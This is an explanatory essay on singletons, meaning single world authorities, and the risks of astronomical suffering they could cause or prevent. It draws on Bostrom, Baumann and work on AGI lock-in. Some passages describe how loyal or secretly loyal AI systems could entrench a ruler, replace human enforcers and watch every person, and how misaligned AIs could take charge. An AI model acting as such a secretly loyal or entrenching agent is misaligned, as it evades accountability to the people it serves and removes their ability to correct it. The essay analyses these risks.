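# Forms of a Singleton and Their Suffering Risks

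## What a singleton is and what counts as a suffering risk

In writing about the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to threaten it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency could be a dictator, an elected world parliament or a machine. People have long debated whether a single world authority would end war or lead to permanent tyranny. A newer worry is that an authority controlling everything within its reach could cause or permit suffering on a scale no state has ever had the means for, and that nobody outside could stop it.

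### The definition and how much it covers

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that ruled every country on Earth would still not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens lived within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe, though, if they were too far apart to affect each other.

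Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human being) could also be a singleton if nothing could thwart its plans, as could an "upload", a biological mind that has been transferred to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, advanced cultures all converge on the same values, and the agency consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on each other, people benefit from joining even if they don't believe in it. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

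So the concept is wider than world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as all humankind united under one common political authority. A moral code could be a singleton without being a political authority. A world government too weak to put down a secession would not be a singleton. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but anyone who acted alone would lose out.

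A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, which contains many people pursuing unrelated goals. A superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and otherwise leaving people alone. Bostrom adds in *The Future of Human Evolution* that such an order could allow novelty and experiment, since it would keep the power to step in later. This is more reassuring about freedom than about suffering. The agency in charge of a varied, permissive world could still tolerate terrible conditions in some part of it, or might never have looked there, so the freedom most inhabitants feel is weak evidence that such conditions don't exist.

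### Five forms

A proposed or emerging singleton is likely to take one of five forms, or a mixture of them.

A single dictator is one person, or one upload, with final authority. A democratic world government gives final authority to voters and their representatives. A global treaty regime keeps states separate but binds them all to common rules, with enforcement that none can escape. Bostrom's closest example is the "stable alliance of leading powers" in *The Future of Human Evolution*. An AI sovereign is a superintelligent AI that pursues open-ended aims on its own authority. The label comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, and the reading notes *Superintelligence 15* compare it with two more limited designs: an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next. A compromise singleton takes its aims from a bargain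 among holders of different values, and either human institutions or a machine might carry out the bargain.

The boundaries between the five forms are loose, since a dictator may govern through an AI and a treaty regime may use one for its inspections. The forms differ in who has final authority, which can be hard to tell from outside. For example, a dictator who no longer understands the AI's advice may not have final authority. Shared values and a self-enforcing moral code are not counted as separate forms, but either could support one of the five. If every member of a treaty regime came to hold the same code, there would be little need for the treaty.

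### What makes suffering a suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome is severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale because the future might hold an enormous number of minds. They cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star lived in misery, 10^16 minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

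Suffering can reach this scale even when most people are happy, so Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers horribly, and the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who weighs total happiness against total suffering, might accept astronomical suffering if it were the only way to get an even larger amount of happiness, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not. Anyone judging a singleton therefore needs to know early which of these views its rulers hold.

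In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann defines an s-risk as involving suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. He therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come about, although it killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Mat Rozas, in *Review of the book* (2023), on Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, finds the definition too restrictive. Nobody can say exactly where a bad future becomes an s-risk, and Rozas would require only "substantial amounts of suffering". Rozas adds that if only the total matters, a galaxy of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of mild discomfort, would count as a very serious s-risk.

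The galaxy example is an objection to defining suffering risks by total suffering, but it hardly affects Sotala and Gloor's definition, which requires the suffering to be severe. The threshold is vague, but this probably matters little when judging a singleton, because one that tolerates industrial cruelty on one planet is already indifferent enough to create a suffering risk, and expansion would bring the suffering to the necessary scale.

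Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Agential suffering is suffering that someone intends. For example, a ruler could use advanced medicine to keep enemies alive indefinitely and continue torturing them. Sadism is rare, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points to a much more common motive, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires.

Incidental suffering is a by-product of some other aim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual example of a civilisation that runs its computing on trillions of artificial minds in terrible conditions because doing so is efficient. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer at all. If they can, the risk depends largely on how hard it is to build useful ones that don't. The danger mostly goes away if this is easy, but otherwise someone has to be willing to bear the extra expense of preventing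 the suffering.

Natural suffering arises without any agent and continues because nobody intervenes, as when animals on a distant planet starve, sicken and eat one another. If settlers brought the animals there, Baumann would call the suffering incidental. He worries least about natural suffering, because he sees no evidence that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide gives more reason for concern, because the absence of visible alien civilisations is little evidence about whether alien animals exist, and the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of supporting life. A singleton also changes the moral character of natural suffering somewhat, because if it could reach such a planet, it could not claim, as one of many powers could, that the suffering was someone else's responsibility.

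S-risks differ from extinction risks in that they fill the future with bad experience rather than ending experience. Sotala and Gloor class outcomes, in increasing order of severity, as "endurable", "terminal" (extinction) and "hellish". Extinction and an s-risk can occur together. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. In its example of an outcome that is neither, an AI keeps humans as pets, limiting what they can become without making them miserable.

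The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but argues for working on them partly because so few people do. This distinction matters when judging a singleton, because reducing the risk of extinction need not reduce s-risks. A singleton might be very good at keeping civilisation alive and spreading it to other stars, but each success would increase the number of beings whose treatment depended on it.

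### Four risk factors and how they combine

Particular scenarios are speculative, so Baumann also asks what would make s-risks in general more likely or more severe. He models this on disaster planning, where bad governance makes an earthquake deadlier but doesn't cause it. He names four such factors in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*.

The simplest risk factor is advanced technology. Without space settlement, or simulations detailed enough to contain minds, the amount of suffering anyone can produce is limited. Another is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, which can happen because the people in charge don't see the danger, because competition leaves them no room for precaution, or because they see it and don't care. A third is inadequate security against those who want to do harm. The last is polarised values, where factions share so little that they override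 each other's moral concerns, miss compromises that would require little sacrifice, and end up in escalating conflict.

A singleton would affect these factors unevenly. It would have all the technology. Competition between top-level powers would no longer be an excuse for carelessness, but ignorance and indifference could remain. Baumann allows that the security factor might cease to apply if a singleton emerged, though he expects the agents of the earlier, divided world to shape whatever emerges. He also suspects that a world in which everybody can defend their territory may be worse for s-risks than a world of strong offence, because nobody can deter a well-defended power from what it does inside its own borders. He is discussing several powers with separate spheres, whereas a singleton's sphere would include everything.

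He guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a part of society that works well can make up for one that doesn't, and with all four factors present no such part is left. If technology is advanced and few people care about suffering, but politics gives every value system a fair hearing, even slight concern could prevent a lot of suffering, since much of it may take little effort to avoid. If values are bitterly polarised, enforcing a basic rule against deliberately harming others or threatening to might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

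This is a guess with no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a singleton could increase expected harm. In a world with many powers, policing may fail in one place and moral concern in another. Under a singleton, one agency does the policing, decides which dangers to study and determines whose values count, so these are more likely to succeed or fail together. If harm rises faster than the number of failures, having them occur together increases the expected harm even if no single failure becomes more likely.

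### Why a singleton could be cure or cause

Bostrom's case in favour rests on problems that may be insoluble while many independent powers share the top level. One is arms races, which are costly even without a war and could end in extinction. Another is a race to colonise space, which on a model by the economist Robin Hanson would burn up the resources of the cosmos unless a singleton prevented it. A third is the danger that one state or clique gains a decisive technological lead and turns it on everybody else. (Bostrom notes that the winner might thereby become a singleton itself. His thought is that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.)

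His remaining problem, evolution, is the one most closely connected with suffering. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he imagines beings who spend some of their resources on what makes life worth living and are outcompeted by others who spend everything on growth. A single country can't escape this by regulating its own population, because selection then acts among countries. Only an authority without competitors can keep taxing the growers and subsidising the rest.

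Sotala and Gloor take a darker scenario from *Superintelligence*, in which anxious or unhappy minds are more productive than contented ones, so a competitive economy would fill up with them. Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but, as Sotala and Gloor observe, his argument depends on productivity and well-being coinciding. If they don't, a singleton may be the only thing that could stop competition from favoring unhappy minds.

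This argument is strong, but it shows only that a singleton would have the power. A ruler without competitors also loses nothing by being cruel or neglectful. Sotala and Gloor make this point about superintelligence, arguing that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a machine with no equals to get along with. They therefore think a superintelligent singleton could be either a cure for s-risks or a cause of them, depending on what it values.

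However, when a state goes bad, other states survive, and rivalry, emigration or a better example abroad may eventually put it right. A singleton has nothing outside it, so if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does. "All the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it, and he thinks surveillance and mind control might make such an order perpetually stable.

The essay *Singleton* weighs the risks and benefits of one world government. Most large existential risks would shrink under a single government, except for a stable tyranny, which is itself an existential risk. One commenter objected that wars between states would become civil wars, secessions and terrorism. That is a fair objection to many plans for world government, but an order that can't suppress such threats isn't yet a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

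The essay calls a world regime acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. That standard is harder to accept here because today's developed democracies have factory farms. A world state could treat its citizens as well as these democracies do and still spread factory farming, or similar treatment of digital minds, to other planets.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. If he is right, we may not be able to reject every form for long, and trying to prevent one or impose one by force can be dangerous. The questions to ask about any proposed singleton are how likely it is to cause vast suffering or allow it to continue, and whether anyone inside could discover that suffering and stop it.

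## How to judge accountability, stability and self-correction

Whether a singleton would notice and stop vast suffering depends on who runs it. Its name and constitution are poor evidence of who that is, because dictatorships can have parliaments too. Anyone judging a singleton therefore needs to find out first who has final authority. They can then ask whether those affected can hold that authority to account, how long it is likely to last, and whether it could find and reverse a terrible mistake.

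### Who is really in charge

Researchers who count political regimes have faced this problem. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) catalogued more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the essential rules for selecting leaders and keeping them in power. They take these rules from the constitution if it is followed in practice. Otherwise, they go by practice and look for the coalition that actually chooses and sustains the leaders. For example, if the constitution promises multi-party elections but a group of army officers picks the president, the regime is defined by how the officers make that choice.

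Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, take a similar approach to the 280 autocracies between 1946 and 2010. They look for the "leadership group", the few people who make the most important decisions, and observe that many autocracies hide their real rules behind a façade of democratic institutions.

Four questions carry this approach over to a singleton:

- Who decides when the highest bodies disagree?
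- Who can remove the decider?
- Who controls the forces, human or machine, that enforce decisions?
- Who can amend the rules?

The best evidence comes from past disputes, such as a veto that held or a leader who lost a vote and left office. A long period without disputes proves little, since people may be afraid to challenge the ruler rather than content.

The power to amend the rules is easy to overlook, but a president who can remove a term limit is not really subject to it. *Render unto Caesar just a little bit longer*, an analysis of political leaders and constitutions from 1875 to 2015, found that "authoritarian-aspiring" presidents who removed term limits increased their time in office by more than 40%. Some of them may have been strong enough to last longer anyway.

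In a hypothetical World Republic, citizens elect a parliament every five years. Turnout is high, the count is honest, and parliament passes budgets and school laws. But a nine-member Safety Commission, left over from an old emergency, commands the satellites and the robotic police. It can strike candidates off the ballot and suspend any law it considers dangerous. Its members serve for life and choose their own successors, and the constitution can't change without their consent. Parliament once tried to cut the commission's budget, but the commission suspended the law and parliament backed down.

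The answer to all four questions is the commission. The World Republic is an oligarchy. Of the five forms, it is closest to a dictatorship, with a committee in place of one person. Its elections are honest, but they decide only what the commission chooses to leave to others. If the commissioners no longer understood their AI adviser, and the police machines would obey the adviser rather than the commissioners, the AI would be the republic's real sovereign.

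Real cases are seldom this clear. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes, including democracies. Djuve and colleagues count 925, mostly because they count a new regime after smaller changes in the rules. In Iran, for example, Geddes and colleagues count one regime from 1925 to 1979 because the monarchy continued. Djuve and colleagues count a new one after the 1953 coup, which removed an elected prime minister with real power.

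Authority can also move gradually. In October 1922 the king of Italy lawfully asked Mussolini to form a government, which at first worked under the existing constitution. Thirteen months later a new electoral law guaranteed the largest party a majority of seats, even if it won only a quarter of the vote. Someone who asked the four questions only in late 1922 might have concluded that little had changed, so they are worth asking again whenever an emergency body appears or an old body hands its work to a machine.

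### Accountability

A government is accountable to someone if it has to tell them what it does, give its reasons, and face punishment for misconduct. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) builds on this definition and separates "answerability", which covers information and reasons, from "enforcement", which covers rewards and penalties. Some institutions provide only one of these. For example, a newspaper can expose a secret prison but can't dismiss the minister responsible.

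Their indices cover 177 countries and territories from 1900 to 2016 and group the evidence by who constrains the government. Vertical accountability is to citizens, and its signs include the quality of elections, the share of the population that can vote, whether the chief executive faces election, and the quality of political parties. Horizontal accountability is to other state institutions, and its signs are courts, legislatures and watchdogs that can investigate and punish the executive. Diagonal accountability comes from the media, civil society and engaged citizens, who supply information and pressure but mostly depend on voters or courts to impose a penalty.

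Countries that do well on one kind of accountability tend to do well on the others, with exceptions. In 2016 Iran had comparatively strong oversight bodies despite low accountability overall, while Bangladesh had weak oversight bodies but a fairly powerful civil society. *Political Accountability*, a briefing from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy worldwide, reports that high levels of vertical accountability appear before high levels of the other kinds. A young world democracy might therefore have good elections well before it had courts that could restrain its police.

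These indices measure accountability to citizens, which is too narrow for judging suffering risks. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two groups who might be entitled to hold the powerful to account: those who entrusted them with power and those affected by their actions. A world parliament gets its power from voters, but its decisions also affect farmed animals and any digital minds that can suffer, none of whom entrusted it with power. The parliament could score near the top of every index without being accountable to anyone for the worst things it allows.

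Beings that can't vote or complain need representatives with real powers. Signs of such powers are that inspectors can enter a farm or a data centre unannounced, and that anyone can go to court on behalf of an animal or a digital mind. Another is that an inspector has shut down a profitable operation and it stayed shut. If nobody can point to such a case, the inspectors can probably demand answers at most.

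### Stability

Stability is the probability that an order, or a particular rule in it, persists over a stated time. It matters which one we measure, because some parts of an order can last much longer than others. A world state could keep a ban on torture for a thousand years while changing its leaders every five. Another might be ruled by the same family for that long, with each heir changing how prisoners are treated.

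Past breakdown rates are a rough guide to how long whole regimes last. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year in the calm decades between 1880 and the First World War, compared with about 20% in the revolutionary year of 1848. At a constant risk of 1% a year, a regime has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 3%, it has about a 5% chance. Regimes broke down more often in poor countries, countries with slow or negative growth, and countries with a mixture of democratic and autocratic features. One proposed explanation for the mixed regimes is that they can neither repress their opponents thoroughly nor give them a fair route to power.

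These figures come from states with neighbours, so they are a weak guide to a singleton. A better sign may be how much a singleton depends on people who could refuse to serve it. A government that needs millions of willing soldiers, tax collectors and engineers can fall when they stop cooperating, regardless of its constitution.

### Self-correction without an outside world

A singleton has no rivals to overtake it, its people have nowhere to emigrate to, and no foreign country can set it a better example. Bostrom lists two other protections that it loses, since no other state can invade or otherwise intervene if it is badly run, and no technology or science can filter in from abroad.

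Such outside influences have mattered in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of Japan, which had almost entirely suppressed guns during its isolation but readopted them after an American fleet arrived in 1853. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The essay *Singleton* asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the 19th century without revolutionary France nearby, and whether the eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed if fewer of their people had left.

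Some regimes improve from the inside. The essay mentions the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, and suggests, from an informal reading of history, that dictatorships aren't very stable. But those countries had rivals to keep up with. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan are the closest cases to a singleton, but the essay gives them little weight because there is no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy.

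Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. People could then move from a bad region to a better one, and a successful region could serve as an example to the rest. This would replace some of the lost protections, but no region could overtake the top agency or intervene against it.

The best sign that an order can correct itself is that it has done so before, even when powerful people lost out. Two useful details are how many years passed between the first credible report of an abuse and the end of the abuse, and what happened to whoever reported it. It also matters whether officials can suspend a practice while they investigate it, because an inquiry into the suffering of digital minds could take decades. An order that sends out settlement ships it can't recall loses some of its ability to correct itself, even if it debates openly at home.

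### What has ended regimes so far

Finnveden and colleagues group the past sources of instability under foreign intervention, ageing and death, social and technological change, and internal rebellion.

Foreign intervention includes conquest, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, as well as the quieter influences on Japan and the Soviet Union.

Ageing and death bring in leaders and voters with different views, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports a study by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime survived through the following year. Both could be right, because a party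 can change its policies while staying in power. Such policy changes matter more for suffering than whether the party stays in power.

Social and technological changes can favour new values. Agriculture brought larger groups of people together and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Rebellion includes popular uprisings and coups. In the data of Djuve and colleagues, coups of all kinds are the most common way for a regime to end, and the natural death of a leader is the rarest. Transformations guided by the people in power, such as a change from monarchy to republic, are almost as common as coups. Finnveden and colleagues don't list these transformations separately, but they matter here because a ruler who is safe from invasion and revolt can still decide to change course.

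A bad regime can end without being replaced by a better one. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down were followed by another autocracy. Past instability therefore gave people under a terrible government repeated chances of something better, though each chance was rather low.

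### How AI could remove these sources of change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take away even those chances. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They focus on lock-in, an event after which some important and previously uncertain feature of the long-term future is largely settled. They imagine an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power and wants to keep certain values in force.

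The institution first needs an exact record of those values. A written text is too crude, because it doesn't cover every case and nobody can ask a dead author about a new dilemma. The institution could instead store a mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever the meaning of a rule was in doubt, it could start up the stored mind and ask.

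The record also has to survive. Digital error correction can protect it, most simply by keeping several copies and using the version that the majority share. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Computers can protect their calculations similarly, by doing each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. The extra work is manageable, because a calculation of w steps needs a number of steps roughly proportional to w log w. This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore spread its copies across the Earth and eventually across other planets.

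An AI that works in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values even if the original mind is stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences. The institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start up many fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, let them discuss it and take a majority vote. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which restates and extends the argument, compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the US Constitution.

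A majority vote among copies of an AI removes random drift, since most copies won't drift in the same direction at once. It doesn't protect against an argument that would persuade every copy. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress. For suffering, this is the most worrying part of the scheme, because a sound argument that the order is cruel might also persuade every copy, and the institution would then keep its AIs away from that argument too.

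Finally, the institution needs a workforce that won't turn against it. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials who could stage a coup, or stand aside while somebody else did. If loyal AIs did every essential job, a strike or mutiny by humans would no longer threaten the institution. The AIs could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall, so a rich institution could afford one loyal AI to watch each person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring dangerous weapons or settling space without permission, and perhaps from spreading certain ideas.

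Together these steps address all four old sources of instability. A world authority has no foreign rivals unless it encounters aliens. AIs don't have to age or die. New technology is unlikely to let a powerless faction overtake an institution that is already far ahead, and a rebellion can't succeed without defectors or comparable force.

### Conditions and doubts

The argument depends on people being able to build AIs that reliably pursue the institution's goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem is easier to solve for lock-in than in general. The AIs need only be about as capable as humans. The institution can also ban less reliable AIs, so its own AIs don't have to compete with them and it can use slow and expensive methods to check them. If the problem remains unsolved, they expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, which would be a separate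 danger and would not restore ordinary politics.

They are confident that information could be preserved and a dominant institution defended, but less sure about giving AIs the right goals and preventing drift. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a centralised world might have a single weakness that a hacker could use to bring down everything. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long by stagnating. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

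These are claims about what is possible, and Finnveden and colleagues say much less about what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that its founders couldn't later change. Most people might also reach similar moral conclusions after enough reflection, and then the choice of founders would matter less.

They also acknowledge, but mostly set aside, a moral problem. Repeatedly resetting an AI, or testing its loyalty in simulated emergencies, could be a serious wrong if the AI can suffer. An institution that did this to billions of minds to protect good values might itself become a suffering risk.

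### Stability that leaves room for correction

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an order can be both stable and able to correct itself. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Loyal AIs could defeat every coup and still hand over power after every election. The techniques that would protect a dictator's wishes could also protect the right to vote from politicians who wanted to abolish it.

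It therefore helps to judge the stability of an order's policies separately from the stability of its procedure for changing them. The most promising combination for preventing suffering is a procedure that nobody can abolish and policies that it can change. An order with permanent policies has to be right from the beginning, including about digital minds and other beings its founders may never have thought about.

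A singleton's ability to correct itself depends largely on whose decisions can change it. If only a dictator can change it, correction has to wait until that person changes their mind. Voters can correct it only if they know what it is doing and are free to object. Forethought notes that after AGI, rulers could design new beings to approve of the regime. Such a regime could keep winning free elections indefinitely, so an observer should also ask who shapes the values of the next generation of voters.

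An open procedure can also make things worse, because voters can restore a cruel practice as well as end one. Openness therefore probably raises the chances of both failure and recovery, and whether this is better on balance depends partly on how far ahead one looks.

### A model of failure and recovery

A simple model shows how this trade works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

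Suppose that an order is always in one of two states, a good one or one of mass suffering. The failure rate, a, is the yearly chance of moving from good to bad. The correction rate, c, is the yearly chance of moving back. Both stay constant. If the chance of correction is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. In general a bad spell lasts 1/c years on average and a good spell lasts 1/a. Over many cycles, the share of time in the bad state is the average bad spell divided by the average length of a full cycle:

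(1/c) / (1/a + 1/c) = a/(a + c)

Compare an open order, which makes mistakes fairly often but usually corrects them, with a closed order that rarely changes for better or worse.

| | Open order | Closed order |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate a, per year | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Correction rate c, per year | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Average good spell | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| Average bad spell | 50 years | 10,000 years |
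| Long-run share of time in the bad state | 4.8% | 50% |
| Average share over the first century, from a good start | 2.8% | 0.5% |

The closed order fails only a tenth as often, but it is about ten times worse in the long run. In the first century, though, it is more than five times better.

The reason is that both orders begin in the good state, and the closed order takes a very long time to leave it. It has about a 1% chance of failing in the first century. If it fails, it does so about halfway through on average and stays bad for the rest, which gives the 0.5%. The open order has about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. Without corrections it would spend nearly 5% of the century in the bad state, and corrections reduce this to 2.8%.

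The exact figures come from following p, the probability of being in the bad state. Each year p rises by a times the probability of being in the good state and falls by c times p. In continuous time this is dp/dt = a(1 − p) − cp, and from a good start the solution is

p(t) = a/(a + c) × (1 − e^(−(a + c)t))

Averaging p over the first T years gives

a/(a + c) × [1 − (1 − e^(−(a + c)T)) / ((a + c)T)]

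and setting T = 100 gives the last row of the table. After about 500 years the closed order becomes more likely than the open one to be in the bad state. After about 960 years its average since the beginning is worse too.

A century of good behaviour is weak evidence of how an order will behave in the long run, since even a closed order would very probably behave well for that long. The later years may also matter more, because a singleton that settles space could have vastly more inhabitants in its thousandth year than in its first. Someone who thinks nobody can predict that far ahead might still give more weight to the first century.

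There are no data on singletons, but the correction rate of 2% is within the range of yearly regime breakdown rates that Djuve and colleagues found for the decades before 1914. It is probably too high even for ordinary states, since many breakdowns only replaced one autocracy with another.

The correction rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and that chance halves in each later one, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power, so a bad period may be permanent unless it ends early.

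If the correction rate falls to zero while failures remain possible, the long-run share of time in the bad state rises to 100%, however small the failure rate. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that a society with some fixed yearly chance of entering a permanently stable state will eventually enter one.

This matters even to someone who thinks correction is probably possible. Suppose the open order has a 90% chance of working as described and a 10% chance of being unable to correct itself. The expected long-run share of time in the bad state then rises from 4.8% to about 14%. Doubling the correction rate in the favourable case would reduce that share only to about 12%, whereas halving the chance that correction is impossible would reduce it to about 9.5%.

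## A single dictator

Final authority is easier to identify in a dictatorship than in the World Republic. One person settles disputes between the highest bodies, commands the enforcers and can rewrite the rules, and nobody has the right to remove that person. Courts, newspapers and a parliament may exist, but only while the dictator tolerates them. Of the forms that humans run, this one has the least accountability by design, because no voters, member states or bargaining partners are entitled to demand anything.

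Dictators have had to keep many people on their side, and for most of them this has been the only real check on their power.

### The people a dictator needs

Soldiers, officials and taxpayers can all refuse to cooperate with a dictator. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at the 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes in power between 1992 and 2019, leaving out monarchies. Of the leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, protests drove out 24% and coups removed 10%. Even the protests depended on insiders, usually in the security forces, who declined to protect the leader or stepped in once the crowds were large enough. In Burkina Faso, for example, parts of the army mutinied in 2011, and Blaise Compaoré resigned amid mass protests three years later.

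Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal machines would take away soldiers' power to refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, describes several ways one person might gain control of such machines. For example, developers might train military AI to obey a head of state rather than the law. AI systems might also be secretly loyal to one person, and could pass that loyalty on to the systems they help build.

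Taxpayers have a less obvious kind of power. Even a selfish government has some reason to look after them, because healthy, educated people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If machines produced nearly all the revenue, that reason would disappear.

The only remaining checks on the ruler would be the few people able to alter the machines, the machines' refusal of any orders, and the ruler's own conscience. An AI that refused to fire on crowds could restrain the ruler as a reluctant soldier would, but only if the ruler couldn't have it retrained. The engineers would probably be a weaker check than an army because they are few and easier to watch or replace.

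### Mass killing by type of regime

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives figures for how many people different kinds of regime have killed. It counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, about 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, so the figures for each kind of regime depend heavily on how one classifies those ten events.

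The count covers intentional killing, which is sometimes hard to distinguish from neglect. It includes the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (25 to 30 million), which it classes as unintended. The essay sorts the killings by who was responsible. It treats a regime as totalitarian if it is authoritarian, imposes complete ideological control, mobilises the whole population and leaves people almost no private life.

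Events with more than 500,000 deaths account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% of these 253 million deaths (153 million), authoritarian regimes for 30% (76 million), and democracies for less than 3%. Rebels and other non-governmental groups were responsible for the rest, less than 10%.

These are shares of deaths rather than risks per year of rule. Democracies were rare for much of the period, which partly explains their low share. Totalitarian regimes were also rare, and most were short-lived, yet they killed more people than everyone else combined. The categories also don't separate rule by one person from rule by a party or a junta. Hitler, Stalin and Mao personally dominated their regimes, but "authoritarian" covers many kinds of government.

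How we count famines affects the democratic share most. If we added both omitted famines and blamed British India's on a democracy, the democratic share could rise to about 11%, while the totalitarian share would stay close to 60%. Calling Britain a democracy is questionable here, since the Indians who starved had no vote in how it governed them. But a world democracy could also affect those who have no vote.

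Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering, which is the bigger problem when judging suffering risks. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of North Korea, which has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades. Nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and it runs prison camps where torture is standard practice. A ruler who used advanced medicine to keep prisoners alive could cause more suffering than any regime in the data without causing any deaths.

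The data also exclude animals, and counting those killed in factory farms would make democracies look much worse. All of these regimes had foreign rivals. Invasions ended the rule of both the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, so their death tolls might have been higher if nobody had been able to invade.

I therefore think the figures are good evidence that unconstrained rulers with an absolutist ideology are unusually dangerous to the people they rule, but only weak evidence about how a dictator would treat animals or digital minds.

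### Caplan's case that tyranny could last

Most totalitarian regimes have been short-lived, but Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that they are not bound to fail. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were very secure even while starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it.

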